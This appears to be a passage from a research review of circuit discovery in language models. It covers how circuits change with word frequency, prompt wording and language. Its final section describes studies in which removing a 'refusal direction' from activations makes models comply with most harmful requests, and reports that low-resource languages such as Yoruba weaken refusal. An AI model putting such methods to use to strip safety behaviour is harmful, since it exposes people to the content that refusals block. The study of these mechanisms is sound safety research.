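The same team repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement. Prompts such as "The dogs near the house" put a noun of the opposite number just before the verb, and the model had to choose between "is" and "are". This produced another 75 circuits. Band-specific edges again helped other bands nearly as much as their own (94% to 99%), and the edges common to most conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. In one of the five models, which has 410 million parameters, band-specific edges still helped their own band significantly more, by 1.9 points.

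The lopsided transfer did not replicate. In four of the five models, transfer was lopsided in the opposite direction, and circuits for rarer words were no longer consistently bigger. Circuit size therefore probably explains the lopsided transfer in the copying task, which is a reason to check sizes before drawing strong conclusions from any one-way transfer.

The negative result has several limits. The copying experiment could reliably detect home advantages only above 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. ACDC keeps or deletes an edge for the whole prompt, so if rare and common words use the same edge at different token positions, the circuits will transfer anyway. The experiment also can't detect different features inside the same component. The agreement replication did not include the representation swaps.

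A separate objection is that what counts as "the same computation" may depend on the method's settings. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small's indirect-object task under 15,840 combinations of defensible settings, about half of which produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. Of the two most common results, one placed the behaviour mainly in early layers and the other mainly in late layers.

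Mahale also checked whether pairs of circuits were right on the same prompts. They agreed 60% of the time, but some agreement is expected by chance. Two circuits that are each right on 90% of prompts, with unrelated errors, will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.015, and Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable. A third of the circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest were right about half the time, so low agreement among them is expected. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even among the largest, which were right about 95% of the time.

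Bayat Makou and colleagues saw something similar. Kappa was near zero for pairs of circuits from the same frequency band and 0.15 to 0.27 for pairs from different bands. Since circuits from the same band agreed no better than circuits from different bands, word frequency doesn't explain the disagreement. Still, circuits that succeed equally often but fail on different prompts are interchangeable only on average, so predicting individual failures also requires the check on the model's mistakes.

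### Scoring components or scoring edges

A circuit is a list of edges, but many studies in effect score it as a list of components. Source-level scoring keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one outgoing edge in the circuit. Edge-level scoring keeps only the listed edges and ablates the rest. If a circuit includes one of a head's 200 outgoing edges, source-level scoring also keeps the other 199.

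Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the difference on the edges that all five copying conditions shared. In the largest model, these edges scored 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, an inflation of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, the inflation was 22 points. A researcher who had only the source-level scores would have judged a badly incomplete circuit to be nearly perfect.

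Edge-level scoring also separates tasks better than removing whole heads and MLP layers. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, copying circuits scored at most about 7% on subject-verb agreement.

Even so, the faithfulness score is not fully trustworthy. Ablation changes the signals that reach the components a circuit keeps, so those components run under conditions that don't occur in the intact model. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits and checked whether the one with the better score also matched the full model's answers more often on fresh prompts. Among circuits from four discovery methods, the circuit with the better score matched less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. When they restored some of the intact model's signals in 100 selected pairs of this kind, the ranking reversed in 96.

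Faithfulness scores depend heavily on the replacement signals. Geng and colleagues made edited versions of a published circuit that completes year ranges. The worse of two versions scored higher on faithfulness in 4.4% of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. Their benchmark also has a weakness, because they measured agreement with the full model while ablating everything outside the circuit. A small gap between two circuits under a single ablation method is weak evidence either way.

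### Would the test have noticed a real difference?

Finding no difference means little if the method could not have detected one. To check whether their method could, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten four-layer transformers on a task with two known routes to an answer. Each prompt had a cue, six random tokens, and then one of the six again. Under one cue, the model had to answer with the token that had followed the repeated token's first appearance. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table it had memorised in training. Two prompts that differed only in the cue could have different correct answers.

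Seven models learned both rules. Before looking for circuits, the researchers took the upper three layers and ablated all the attention heads and, separately, all the MLP layers. In one model, ablating the heads cut copying accuracy from 100% to 0% but left the memorised table intact. Ablating the MLP layers cut accuracy on the table to 20% and left copying at 99%. Six models showed this separation. The seventh also used attention for the table, so the researchers excluded it.

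They then ran the same pipeline as before, with detection criteria fixed in advance, and all six models met them. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

So the pipeline can detect a clean split between attention and MLP layers in a tiny model. A pretrained model may divide the work less neatly, with two sets of heads sharing part of a route, and the control doesn't show that the pipeline would detect that. The control also doesn't guard against the opposite mistake, where different mechanisms look the same. Franco and colleagues found that in the indirect-object task, the same head can receive different signals on different prompts. A list of edges would not show this difference.

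### Disagreement between prompts and between methods

How stable a mechanism looks depends on the unit of analysis. Li and Subramani measured the share of each prompt's circuit made up of components that appeared in the circuits for at least half of that task's prompts. The share was about 4% for individual neurons. For attention heads and MLP layers, the median was 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with relevance patching, a related method that calculates the output's sensitivity differently. A change in neurons after a context shift is therefore evidence of a new mechanism only if it is larger than the usual change between prompts in the same context.

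The choice of discovery method can affect a circuit more than the choice of task. When Li and Subramani applied both methods to the same task in the same model, the circuits of heads and MLP layers overlapped by only 0.23 on average, whereas circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Much of the overlap between tasks seems to come from EAP-IG's tendency to select MLP layers, which made up more than 90% of its circuits in the two Gemma 2 models. Each model has 234 components, so a circuit made of the top tenth has 23, and because nearly all of these are drawn from the same 26 MLP layers, circuits for any two tasks will almost inevitably overlap.

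A comparison between contexts should therefore use the same method in both. A second method is useful for repeating the whole comparison, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with EAP-IG. Its copying circuits overlapped with ACDC's by 0.28 to 0.60. Because EAP-IG's circuits performed poorly at ACDC's sizes, they also tested larger ones. The home advantage did not exceed 4.6 points at any size, and its direction varied. The two methods therefore led to the same conclusion about word frequency, although they selected partly different edges.

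### A checklist

Someone who finds different circuits in two contexts can work through these checks before concluding that the mechanism changed.

1. **Repeat the extraction.** Use fresh prompts from the same context at least three times, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keep the edges that recur in most runs. The two contexts should differ by clearly more than the repeats do.
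2. **Use a second method.** Expect different edges, and check whether both methods give the same verdict about the contexts.
3. **Score at edge level.** Do it with more than one kind of ablation.
4. **Transfer both ways.** Keep the circuits close in size, so that a lopsided result can't come from one of them being bigger.
5. **Swap representations between contexts.** Try several layers, because a swap that works only near the output reveals little about the route.
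6. **Include a positive control.** Run the whole procedure on two conditions that are known to rely on different components. If it misses that difference, its failure to find one elsewhere is uninformative.

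## Changing the wording of the prompt

Rewording a prompt is a mild context shift, and researchers have studied it most closely on the indirect-object task. A detailed account of how GPT-2 small does this task appeared in 2022. Later work on reworded prompts mostly supports that account's list of attention heads, but casts doubt on the simple algorithm the heads were supposed to carry out.

### The circuit from 2022

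Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names, discards any that occur twice, and then outputs the one left over.

They found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. In ordinary activation patching, a change to one component can affect everything downstream, whereas path patching passes the change only along chosen routes. This separates heads that act directly on the output from heads that act through other heads.

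In the standard example, where John gives Mary a drink, duplicate-token heads at John's second mention attend back to his first mention and record where it was. Induction heads do the same job by attending to the token just after the first mention. At the final token, four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second mention, pick up this information and change the queries of the name-mover heads, (9,6), (9,9) and (10,0), so that they attend less to John. The name movers put 59% of their attention on Mary on average, and they copy whichever name they attend to.

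The S-inhibition heads pass on both a name to avoid and a position in the sentence to avoid, regardless of which name is there. Wang and colleagues separated these two signals by building prompts that inverted only one of them, and found that position mattered more.

They also reported gaps in the account. When they knocked out all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over. They then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. The largest discrepancy they found was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

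### Prompts on which the algorithm should fail

If both names occur twice, discarding the repeated names leaves no answer. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this case by adding "Mary was happy" to the prompt before John gives the drink. A harder version also added "Mary sat on a bench", so that Mary occurs three times and John twice. A model that suppressed the most repeated name would then answer "John". They ran 200 prompts of each kind through the full model and the 2022 circuit, and measured faithfulness as the plain ratio of the two logit differences, as Wang and colleagues had.

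| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary named twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary named three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model gets worse as Mary's name recurs, but the circuit barely does. By the third row it is far better than the model it is supposed to explain, on prompts that its own algorithm can't solve. The cause lies in how the experimenter scores the circuit:

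1. The 2022 circuit specifies token positions as well as heads. In the original prompts only John's name repeats, so the only important route into the duplicate-token heads starts at his second mention. The circuit keeps that route and leaves out the matching routes from other tokens.
2. To score the circuit, the experimenter replaces everything outside it with averages. On the new prompts, this also erases the information that Mary's name repeats.
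3. The duplicate-token and induction heads therefore flag only John.
4. The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from John, and the name movers copy "Mary".

John's second mention is always the wrong answer, so a circuit that keeps only the route from that mention is given the name to reject. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", after S2, their label for that token. S-inhibition head (8,6) splits its attention about evenly between the second mentions of the two names in the full model, but in the circuit it attends to John's more than twice as much as to Mary's. Rai and colleagues kept or removed each edge at all positions together, which prevents this. That may be why their two-person circuit did not outscore the model on prompts that repeat both names.

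Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits on the new prompts. They found no additional name movers, and the same S-inhibition heads mattered most. Both new circuits contain all 26 original heads, a node overlap of 100%. The number of edges rises from 110 to 120 when Mary's name occurs twice and to 130 when it occurs three times, which gives edge overlaps of 92% and 85%. The added edges run from Mary's extra mentions to the duplicate-token heads and the heads that supply them. With these edges, faithfulness falls to 0.77 and 0.79. Some of the overlap is built in because the researchers made the new circuits by adding routes to the old one, though their search could have found other important heads and did not.

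The model marks both names as repeated but still ranks "Mary" above "John" about 89% of the time when her name occurs twice. Two S-inhibition heads, (7,3) and (7,9), probably help, since they attend mostly to John's second mention even in the full model. The model also does better when Mary comes first, and head (2,2), early in the circuit, attends more to the position after whichever name came first. Nainani and colleagues suggest that this head determines which name is suppressed, but their evidence is mainly attention patterns, and they left the details to later work.

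### Tracing a circuit for a single prompt

Franco and colleagues built ACC++ (attention-causal communication) to find out what information each head receives. It traces a circuit for one prompt from a single run of the model. It needs no second prompt and no averages, so it can't leak the answer as happens in S2 hacking.

The method explains why a head at one token, d, attends to an earlier token, s. Before the softmax, the head's attention score is a product of the two residual streams x_d and x_s with a fixed matrix, which combines the head's query and key weights. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to break up a matrix, turns this score into a sum:

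score(d, s) = Σₖ σₖ (x_d · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s)

Each k is a channel with strength σₖ that raises the score when the stream at d points along uₖ and the stream at s points along vₖ. The residual stream is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so each term can also be split by component. A candidate signal is one component's contribution along one of these directions.

ACC++ ranks the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, then removes them, largest effect first, until the weight falls below a threshold. For the English prompts, the threshold was 2.5 times the weight the token would get if the head attended evenly to all available tokens. The removed candidates are the signals that caused the attention.

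Suppose a head can attend to four tokens and three of them score 0. The fourth token's score comes entirely from one channel, with σ = 1, and its residual stream has a projection of 1.5 along v. At d, three components have written 2.0, 1.0 and −0.5 along u, so they contribute 3.0, 1.5 and −0.75 to the score. The total is 3.75, which gives the fourth token an attention weight of e^3.75 / (e^3.75 + 3), or 0.93. Removing the largest contribution lowers the score to 0.75 and the weight to 0.41. This is below the threshold of 2.5 / 4 = 0.625, so the method stops and keeps one signal.

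ACC++ starts at the components that directly push the output towards the right answer. It finds the signals behind each head's attention, moves to the components that wrote them, and repeats until no attention is left to explain. Its circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small averaged 154 edges, compared with 639 for its predecessor. Removing the signals changed the model's performance much more than removing random ones. But ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal, and Franco and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold is a rule of thumb.

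### Name order in GPT-2, surface wording in Pythia

Franco and colleagues generated 3,000 prompts from 15 wordings, each with the two names in either order. They traced every prompt that the model answered correctly, measured how many signals each pair of circuits shared, and grouped similar circuits.

GPT-2 small's circuits fell into two clean groups, one for each name order, with no clear grouping by wording within them. In Pythia-160M, a similarly small model, the circuits formed many smaller groups that mostly depended on wording rather than name order. Gemma-2 2B's circuits tended to separate by name order, but only loosely. In general, the groups were clearer when the researchers compared signals than when they compared only components or edges. The same method also separates prompts by language.

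For Pythia, they explained the difference between two of the wordings, "working at the store" and "commuting to the station". Most of the same heads play the same role in both. But the second wording contains an extra "to", which the model has to distinguish from the "to" at the end of the prompt. In that circuit, head (4,5) also acts on the final "to" and marks it as the word before a noun phrase. Some of Pythia's groups may therefore reflect small changes to the same core circuit, although one pair of wordings is weak evidence about all 15.

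In GPT-2 small, the main difference is in what reaches head (9,9). One trace is for "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", where the giver comes first:

1. Several MLP layers mark "Kelly" as a proper noun.
2. Four heads add a signal to "Kelly" with the label "second item in a parallel pair". Some of them rely on the proper-noun mark.
3. Head (8,6) attends from the final "to" to Jack's second mention, and writes the same "second item" signal at "to".
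4. Head (9,9) matches the signal at "to" with the one at "Kelly", attends to "Kelly" and copies the name to the output.

The other trace is for "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", where the recipient comes first. The "second item" is now Daniel, the wrong answer, so the model needs other cues:

1. Five MLP layers and head (0,8) mark "Justin" as a proper noun.
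2. The final "to" carries a matching proper-noun signal, which draws heads (9,9) and (10,0) towards "Justin".
3. Other signals have vaguer labels, such as "structural or sequence-completing token", and identify "Justin" by its role in the sentence's parallel structure.
4. Head (9,9) attends to "Justin" and copies the name.

The researchers compared the signals using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For head (9,9), the signals at the final "to" had a negative similarity between the two orders, and the signals on the name side had a similarity near zero. Head (5,9) received almost identical signals in both orders.

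Franco and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 small uses distinct mechanisms for the two orders, but a single mechanism is a simpler possibility. In the 2022 account, the S-inhibition heads pass on the place in the sentence to avoid (the first when the giver comes first, the second when the recipient does). A single mechanism would therefore need to send head (9,9) roughly opposite signals in the two orders, which fits the negative similarity. This explanation fits less well with the unrelated signals on the name side and the lack of any heads marking "Justin" as the first item.

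Copying the signal at the final "to" from a giver-first prompt into a recipient-first prompt could help to settle this. If head (9,9) then attended to the second name, the two orders would probably share a code for position and differ only in the signal's value. If it attended to no particular token, the case for two mechanisms would be stronger.

The labels are weaker evidence than the traces. The AI model Gemini 3 Flash wrote the labels from examples of text in which each signal was strong, and another model, Claude, helped reduce the traces to their main paths. Many of the texts behind the label "second item" are code or formulas, such as the y that follows an x. In a larger automated check, 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B had labels that a judge model accepted more often on text where the signal was strong than on random text. Each walk-through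 is based on a single prompt, chosen as typical of its group.

### Heads that several wordings share

A prompt can describe a task, as in "The capital city of Japan is", or give examples of it, as in "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". Earlier work had found that models use mostly different attention heads to represent the task in these two styles. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for heads that models use for both styles.

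They used the model's vocabulary to convert each head's output into words, then looked for words that describe the task. For example, head (16,25) of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produces "cities" for both prompts about Japan's capital, and "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. The researchers call heads like this lexical task heads. Across 17 simple tasks, the two prompt styles shared an average of 73% of them.

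The 73% figure covers only heads whose output spells out the task, so it doesn't measure how much of the whole mechanism is shared. The test is also lenient, because a head passes if one of its top ten words matches on at least a tenth of a style's prompts. Patching gives better evidence that the shared heads do the same thing. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' activations over prompts in one style, scaled them up and copied them into the prompt "Japan:", which doesn't specify a task. Activations from either style raised accuracy by similar amounts, while those from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not. The heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, so for some tasks most of the mechanism lies elsewhere.

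The strength of these heads helps explain why a prompt's wording affects accuracy, which varied by up to a factor of four on one task, naming antonyms. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the shared heads, and more strongly. Adding examples to a prompt had the same effect. In 14 of the 17 tasks, the number or strength of the activated heads rose with accuracy. Boosting the heads on prompts that had failed corrected some of the answers.

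A prompt can also activate the wrong task. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge", because the missile example fits both "who made it" and "which country is it from". Prompts like this activated the heads for makers less and the heads for countries more.

Circuits also share some edges across smaller rewordings. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) compared 500-edge circuits from paraphrases of one indirect-object prompt with a circuit averaged over 1,000 prompts. All of them shared 66 edges, or 13% of each circuit. Circuits also vary when only the sample of prompts changes, so we can't infer much from this low overlap alone about how much the wording matters.

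*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing baseline for a different task, grading text. Circuits from paraphrased instructions overlapped with the original circuits about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped with each other. Only renaming the labels for the parts of the prompt noticeably reduced the overlap.

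Changing the answer format had a larger effect. Gemma-3-12B rated two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Feldhus and colleagues found that ratings and yes-or-no answers share a set of components in the middle and late layers, then use different branches near the output. On a grammar task in Gemma-3-12B, 3 of the 17 heads they analysed served both formats, 9 served only ratings and 5 served only yes-or-no answers. They conclude that the model's judgement is stable but the conversion of that judgement into an answer is fragile. One reason for caution is that, in four of the five models, the shared components were almost all MLP layers, which related methods tend to select whatever the task.

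### When the question changes but the facts do not

A small change in wording can also change the question, and the same attention heads may then play different roles. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) tested this in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, using prompts that stated which of three links, A→B, B→C and A→C, were present. One question asked whether A→B and B→C were both present, and another asked whether A→C was. In each model, they selected three heads, slightly changed the output of one and measured how the others responded.

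Changing the question changed the pattern of influence among the same components in all five models tested. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the first head's influence on the third more than doubled, from 0.0107 to 0.0238, and the first head's influence on the second switched from negative to slightly positive.

They then edited activations to change which question the model answered, while keeping the prompt the same. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, they computed the average difference in early activations between prompts with the question "Is the edge in Fact 2 present?" and prompts with the same question about Fact 1. Adding this difference when the prompt was about Fact 1 made the model answer about Fact 2, and subtracting it had the reverse effect. Across both directions, the answer switched on all 512 prompts where the two questions had different answers, and stayed correct on all 512 where they had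 the same answer. Random edits of the same kind left every answer unchanged.

The later heads changed what they responded to. In Gemma, Fact 2's share of the response rose by 79 percentage points in one head and 97 in another. In Qwen, the rises were 69 and 92 points. But restoring either head to its original output undid less than 2% of the edit's effect on the answer. The two heads show what the model is attending to, but neither controls the answer alone. The prompts were short and artificial, so these shifts may differ in size in ordinary text.

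For someone comparing two wordings, the risk is that the model reads one of them as a different question.

### What to vary and how to read the result

A check on wording should start with paraphrases that change nothing the task depends on, and compare the result with two halves of the original prompts. After that, it should change one feature at a time:

- the order of the people or items, which separated the circuits in GPT-2 small
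- the number of times each name occurs, and repeats of small words such as "to"
- the labels, including names replaced with letters and new headings for the parts of the prompt
- the style, from instructions to examples, and the number of examples
- the format of the answer

The four possible outcomes of a context shift leave different traces.

| Outcome | What the experimenter would see | Example |
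|---|---|---|
| Different components do the work | Circuits differ by more than the two halves do, and neither works on the other wording | "Person X" in place of "Mary" in GPT-2 small |
| The same components receive different signals | Lists of heads match and circuits may transfer, but the inputs to a shared head differ | Head (9,9) in the two name orders |
| The same mechanism runs at a different strength | The same heads write the same information more weakly, and boosting them repairs some answers | Yang and colleagues' task heads on prompts that fail |
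| The behaviour changes | The model's accuracy or logit difference falls, and a circuit that still scores well stops matching it | Mary's name repeated |

One rewording can produce several of these outcomes. Repeating Mary's name weakens GPT-2 small's preference for the right answer and sends a conflicting signal to the S-inhibition heads. A list of heads would show neither change, so the experimenter also needs to compare the model's accuracy and the signals at each token.

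## Changing the language

Even when the task stays the same, translating a prompt changes the context more than rewording it does, because translation replaces nearly every token. For all three behaviours introduced at the start, models reuse part of the mechanism across languages. Which parts vary depends on the behaviour, and this affects how well a finding made in English applies to other languages.

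### Naming the indirect object

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Same but Different*, compared English with Chinese in BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model. They translated 15 wordings of the task into Chinese and had native speakers check them. The model preferred the right name on every English prompt and on 95% of the Chinese ones. On 50 prompts in each language, the researchers counted how often each attention head made a large contribution to the residual stream. The English and Chinese counts had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.48 between the counts for the English task and those for an unrelated English task, putting verbs into the past tense.

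Many of the heads that the two English tasks shared were also active in Chinese, so some of the overlap probably comes from heads that the model uses for almost everything. The control is also little help in judging how close 0.72 is to the maximum. Judging this would require a second sample of English prompts, since even two English samples would not correlate perfectly.

Using path patching, Zhang and colleagues found heads in both languages with the roles known from GPT-2 small, such as S-inhibition heads and name movers. Mostly the same heads filled each role in English and in Chinese. The researchers also compared GPT-2 small with a separately trained Chinese model of the same design and found a similar division of labour. The sharing inside BLOOM may therefore be partly due to the task, which seems to lead models to this solution whatever language they learn.

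They then chose a task on which the two languages differ. After "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", English needs "walked", while Chinese uses the same form of the verb in both sentences. In Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, three late heads promoted the verb itself in both languages. Two others, (19,4) and (19,5), promoted past-tense forms and mattered mainly in English. Switching off the last few MLP layers cut the model's accuracy at choosing the past over the present form in English from 97% to 47%. In Chinese, the share of prompts on which the right verb ranked first fell only from 25.1% to 24.2%, but that share was already low, which weakens the comparison. The English prompt also requires an extra step, so the task changes along with the language. Still, the result suggests that the model adds language-specific parts to a shared core where the grammar requires them.

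Franco and colleagues used ACC++, their method for tracing signals, to check whether shared heads also receive the same information in each language. They wrote 800 prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, with four wordings and both name orders. In mGPT, a multilingual model, mostly the same heads and MLP layers were active in all four languages.

When the researchers grouped mGPT's circuits by the signals they contained, the circuits separated first by the order of the two names in the prompt and then by language, although Spanish and Portuguese were more mixed than the others. Gemma-2 2B's circuits separated by language and not by name order. Both models fit the second of the four outcomes of a context shift, in which the same components receive different signals, but more of mGPT's signals are the same across languages.

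Franco and colleagues also asked whether related languages have more similar circuits. For each pair of languages, they matched prompts by wording and name order and measured the proportion of signals that the two circuits did not share. They compared the average for each pair with distances between the languages from URIEL+, a database of language features.

| Model | Correlation with distance in syntax | Correlation with distance in ancestry |
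|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Four languages give only six pairs, and Franco and colleagues describe the result as suggestive. Three of the pairs compare English with a Romance language and the other three compare two Romance languages, so much of the correlation could come from English circuits differing from the rest. Related languages also share words, such as "restaurante" in the Spanish and Portuguese prompts, and identical tokens may lead to similar signals even if the model treats the grammar differently.

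### Recalling a fact

Changing the language could affect any of the three steps of recall known from English models: enriching the subject's representation, passing the relation to the last token, and extracting the answer.

In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) examined English and ten other languages in three multilingual models. XGLM and EuroLLM are built like GPT. The third, mT5, has a separate encoder that reads the prompt and a decoder that writes the answer. The researchers used only facts that a model recalled correctly and dropped languages with too few of them, which left seven languages for XGLM and eight for EuroLLM.

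Their main experiment copied the residual stream at the last token of an English prompt into the same layer of a run on another prompt. If the last token carries only part of the task at that layer, the answer combines that part with the rest of the task from the second prompt.

| English prompt copied from | Prompt copied into | Telling answer | What the copied token carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | "The language spoken in Germany is" | "Berlin" | The relation, but not yet the answer |
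| "France's capital is" | "El idioma oficial de Francia es" (the official language of France is) | "París", in Spanish | The relation, but not yet the language |
| "France's capital is" | "La capital de Alemania es" (the capital of Germany is) | "Berlin", in English | The relation and the language, but not yet the answer |

In XGLM and EuroLLM, these answers appeared at different layers. Copies from the middle layers changed the relation and left the answer in the language of the second prompt. Copies from somewhat later layers, just before extraction began, also switched the answer to English. Copies from still later layers transferred the whole answer. So the relation reaches the last token first, then the language, then the object. In mT5, the relation and the language arrived at about the same layers. Fierro and colleagues suggest that its decoder does not need to collect them in stages,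 because it can access the encoder's final representation of the prompt at every layer.

The last-token representation from an English prompt works with a subject named in Spanish, so the languages largely share their representations of subjects and relations. Extraction depends more on the language, and not only because it has to produce a word in the right language. In XGLM and EuroLLM, MLP layers did much of the extraction for most languages, while attention dominated in English. Someone who located extraction in English and then edited or monitored only the attention heads could therefore miss much of it in other languages.

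Fierro and colleagues studied only successful recall, and every copy came from an English prompt. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also covers failures. They put 477 facts, covering ten relations such as a country's currency or a musician's instrument, into English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. Llama-3.2-3B completed only 21.3% of the prompts correctly.

Lu and colleagues tracked the answer using the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at a middle layer into words as though the model ended there. On Japanese prompts that the model got right, the English answer began to rise in the ranking of predicted words at around layer 10 and reached the top, on average, at layer 21. The Japanese answer overtook it only in the last few layers. They conclude that the model recalls the fact by a mechanism centred on English and then converts the answer into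 the language of the prompt.

In 21.7% of the errors, the right English answer appeared at around layer 21, but the model failed to convert it into the language of the prompt. In the other 78.3%, the right English answer never appeared. Conversion failures occurred on about 17% of all prompts and recall failures on about 62%.

The model often failed at conversion despite being able to translate. When the researchers gave it the English answer and asked for a translation, it was right 56.1% of the time. The same late MLP layers handled conversion during both recall and translation, but their neuron activations had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. Lu and colleagues took the average activation on translation prompts, subtracted the average on recall prompts, and added the difference to the last token at layer 21 during recall. Among prompts where the English answer had surfaced,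 the share that ended in the right word rose from 39.6% to 67.7%.

To study the recall failures, the researchers looked one stage earlier. At layer 16, the English word for the relation, such as "religion", ranked first at the last token on 43.3% of English prompts but only 32.7% of prompts in other languages. They averaged the last token's activation over prompts that included five solved examples, then added this average at layer 3 in runs without examples. The relation could then be identified at the last token more often, and the attention heads that matter most for recall in English became more active on prompts in other languages.

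Together the two repairs raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points, and by 37.6 points in the language where the model had done worst. They beat a three-step procedure in which the model translated the question into English, answered it and translated the answer back. Further training on such facts and putting five solved examples in the prompt both did better overall, so the repairs are more useful as evidence about the mechanism than as a technique. One vector improved recall in all five non-English languages, which suggests the third outcome, that the model has a shared recall mechanism but engages it too weakly outside English. The conversion step looks less uniform, because its neuron activations only loosely matched those for translation.

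The two studies reach different conclusions about whether the model recalls the fact in English or in a form that belongs to no language. The experiments of Fierro and colleagues fit either view, since a shared middle stage could be English or neutral. The logit lens can't settle the question either, because it has to express every activation as a word, and in a model trained mostly on English the nearest word to a neutral concept may well be English. The studies also used different models. Lu and colleagues tested one Llama model, whereas Fierro and colleagues tested XGLM and EuroLLM, which had much more multilingual training. In both studies, the language of the answer takes effect late, after the model has interpreted the question.

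### Refusing a harmful request

Developers do most of their safety training in English, and *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, reports that the resulting behaviour often degrades in languages with little training data. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap in 14 languages. The researchers machine-translated 572 harmful requests into each one, translated the replies back into English, and used a classifier to judge them. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the compliance rate, meaning the share of requests the model failed to refuse, was 1.9% in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. The paper calls a language safety-aligned if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it.

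They then estimated a refusal direction from English prompts, as the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and removed it while the model responded in other languages. Compliance with harmful requests rose substantially in every language and model they tested. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma-2-9B already complied with 57% of the requests, compliance rose to 87%.

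The reverse experiment used directions estimated in German, Chinese and Thai. Removing any one of them raised compliance to around 90% or more in the other safety-aligned languages. Adding a direction from English, German or Thai reduced compliance to near zero in most languages. The effect was again weaker in Yoruba, where adding the English direction reduced Gemma's compliance from 58% to 28%. The directions from different languages were also roughly parallel.

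One direction can control refusal in every language even if the model refuses much less often in some of them, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the model refuses whenever an activation's component along the refusal direction exceeds 3. Harmful requests average 5 in English, 3.2 in Korean and 1.5 in Yoruba, and harmless requests average 1 in all three. Without intervention, the model refuses nearly all the harmful English requests, many of the Korean ones and few of the Yoruba ones. Removing the direction sets this component to 0 for every request and ends refusals in all three languages. Adding 4 to the component raises every request above the threshold, including harmless ones. Both interventions therefore work in every language, although the model on its own distinguishes harmful requests well only in English.

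Wang and colleagues explain the failures in much the same way. They argue that in many languages the activations for harmful and harmless requests lie too close together to trigger refusal reliably. They measured the separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two clusters are compact and far apart and near 0 when they overlap. In Llama the score was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.24 for German, Thai and Chinese.

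However, this measure doesn't track the failures closely. Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German's 0.22, although Llama complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's score to harmful requests that form a compact cluster in the wrong place. If refusal depends on crossing the threshold, harmful requests have to move far enough along the refusal direction, and forming a compact cluster doesn't guarantee that they do.

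Their other evidence on this is more direct. The activations for harmful requests that got past refusal lay between those for refused harmful requests and those for harmless requests. The researchers computed the average difference between the activations for harmful requests that got through and those that were refused. Shifting the activations along this difference towards the refused group made the models refuse nearly all the requests that had got through, while the opposite shift let through 20% to 70% of the refused requests.

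### Languages where the model rarely refuses

Yoruba, the exception in that study, was also its only truly low-resource language. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian). The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, before any intervention and after Ivanova removed a direction estimated in each language.

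| Language of the request | No intervention | English direction removed | Belarusian direction removed | Bashkir direction removed | Tajik direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | 99.8 | 93.2 | 5.9 | 33.2 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 99.8 | 95.5 | 43.9 | 71.9 |
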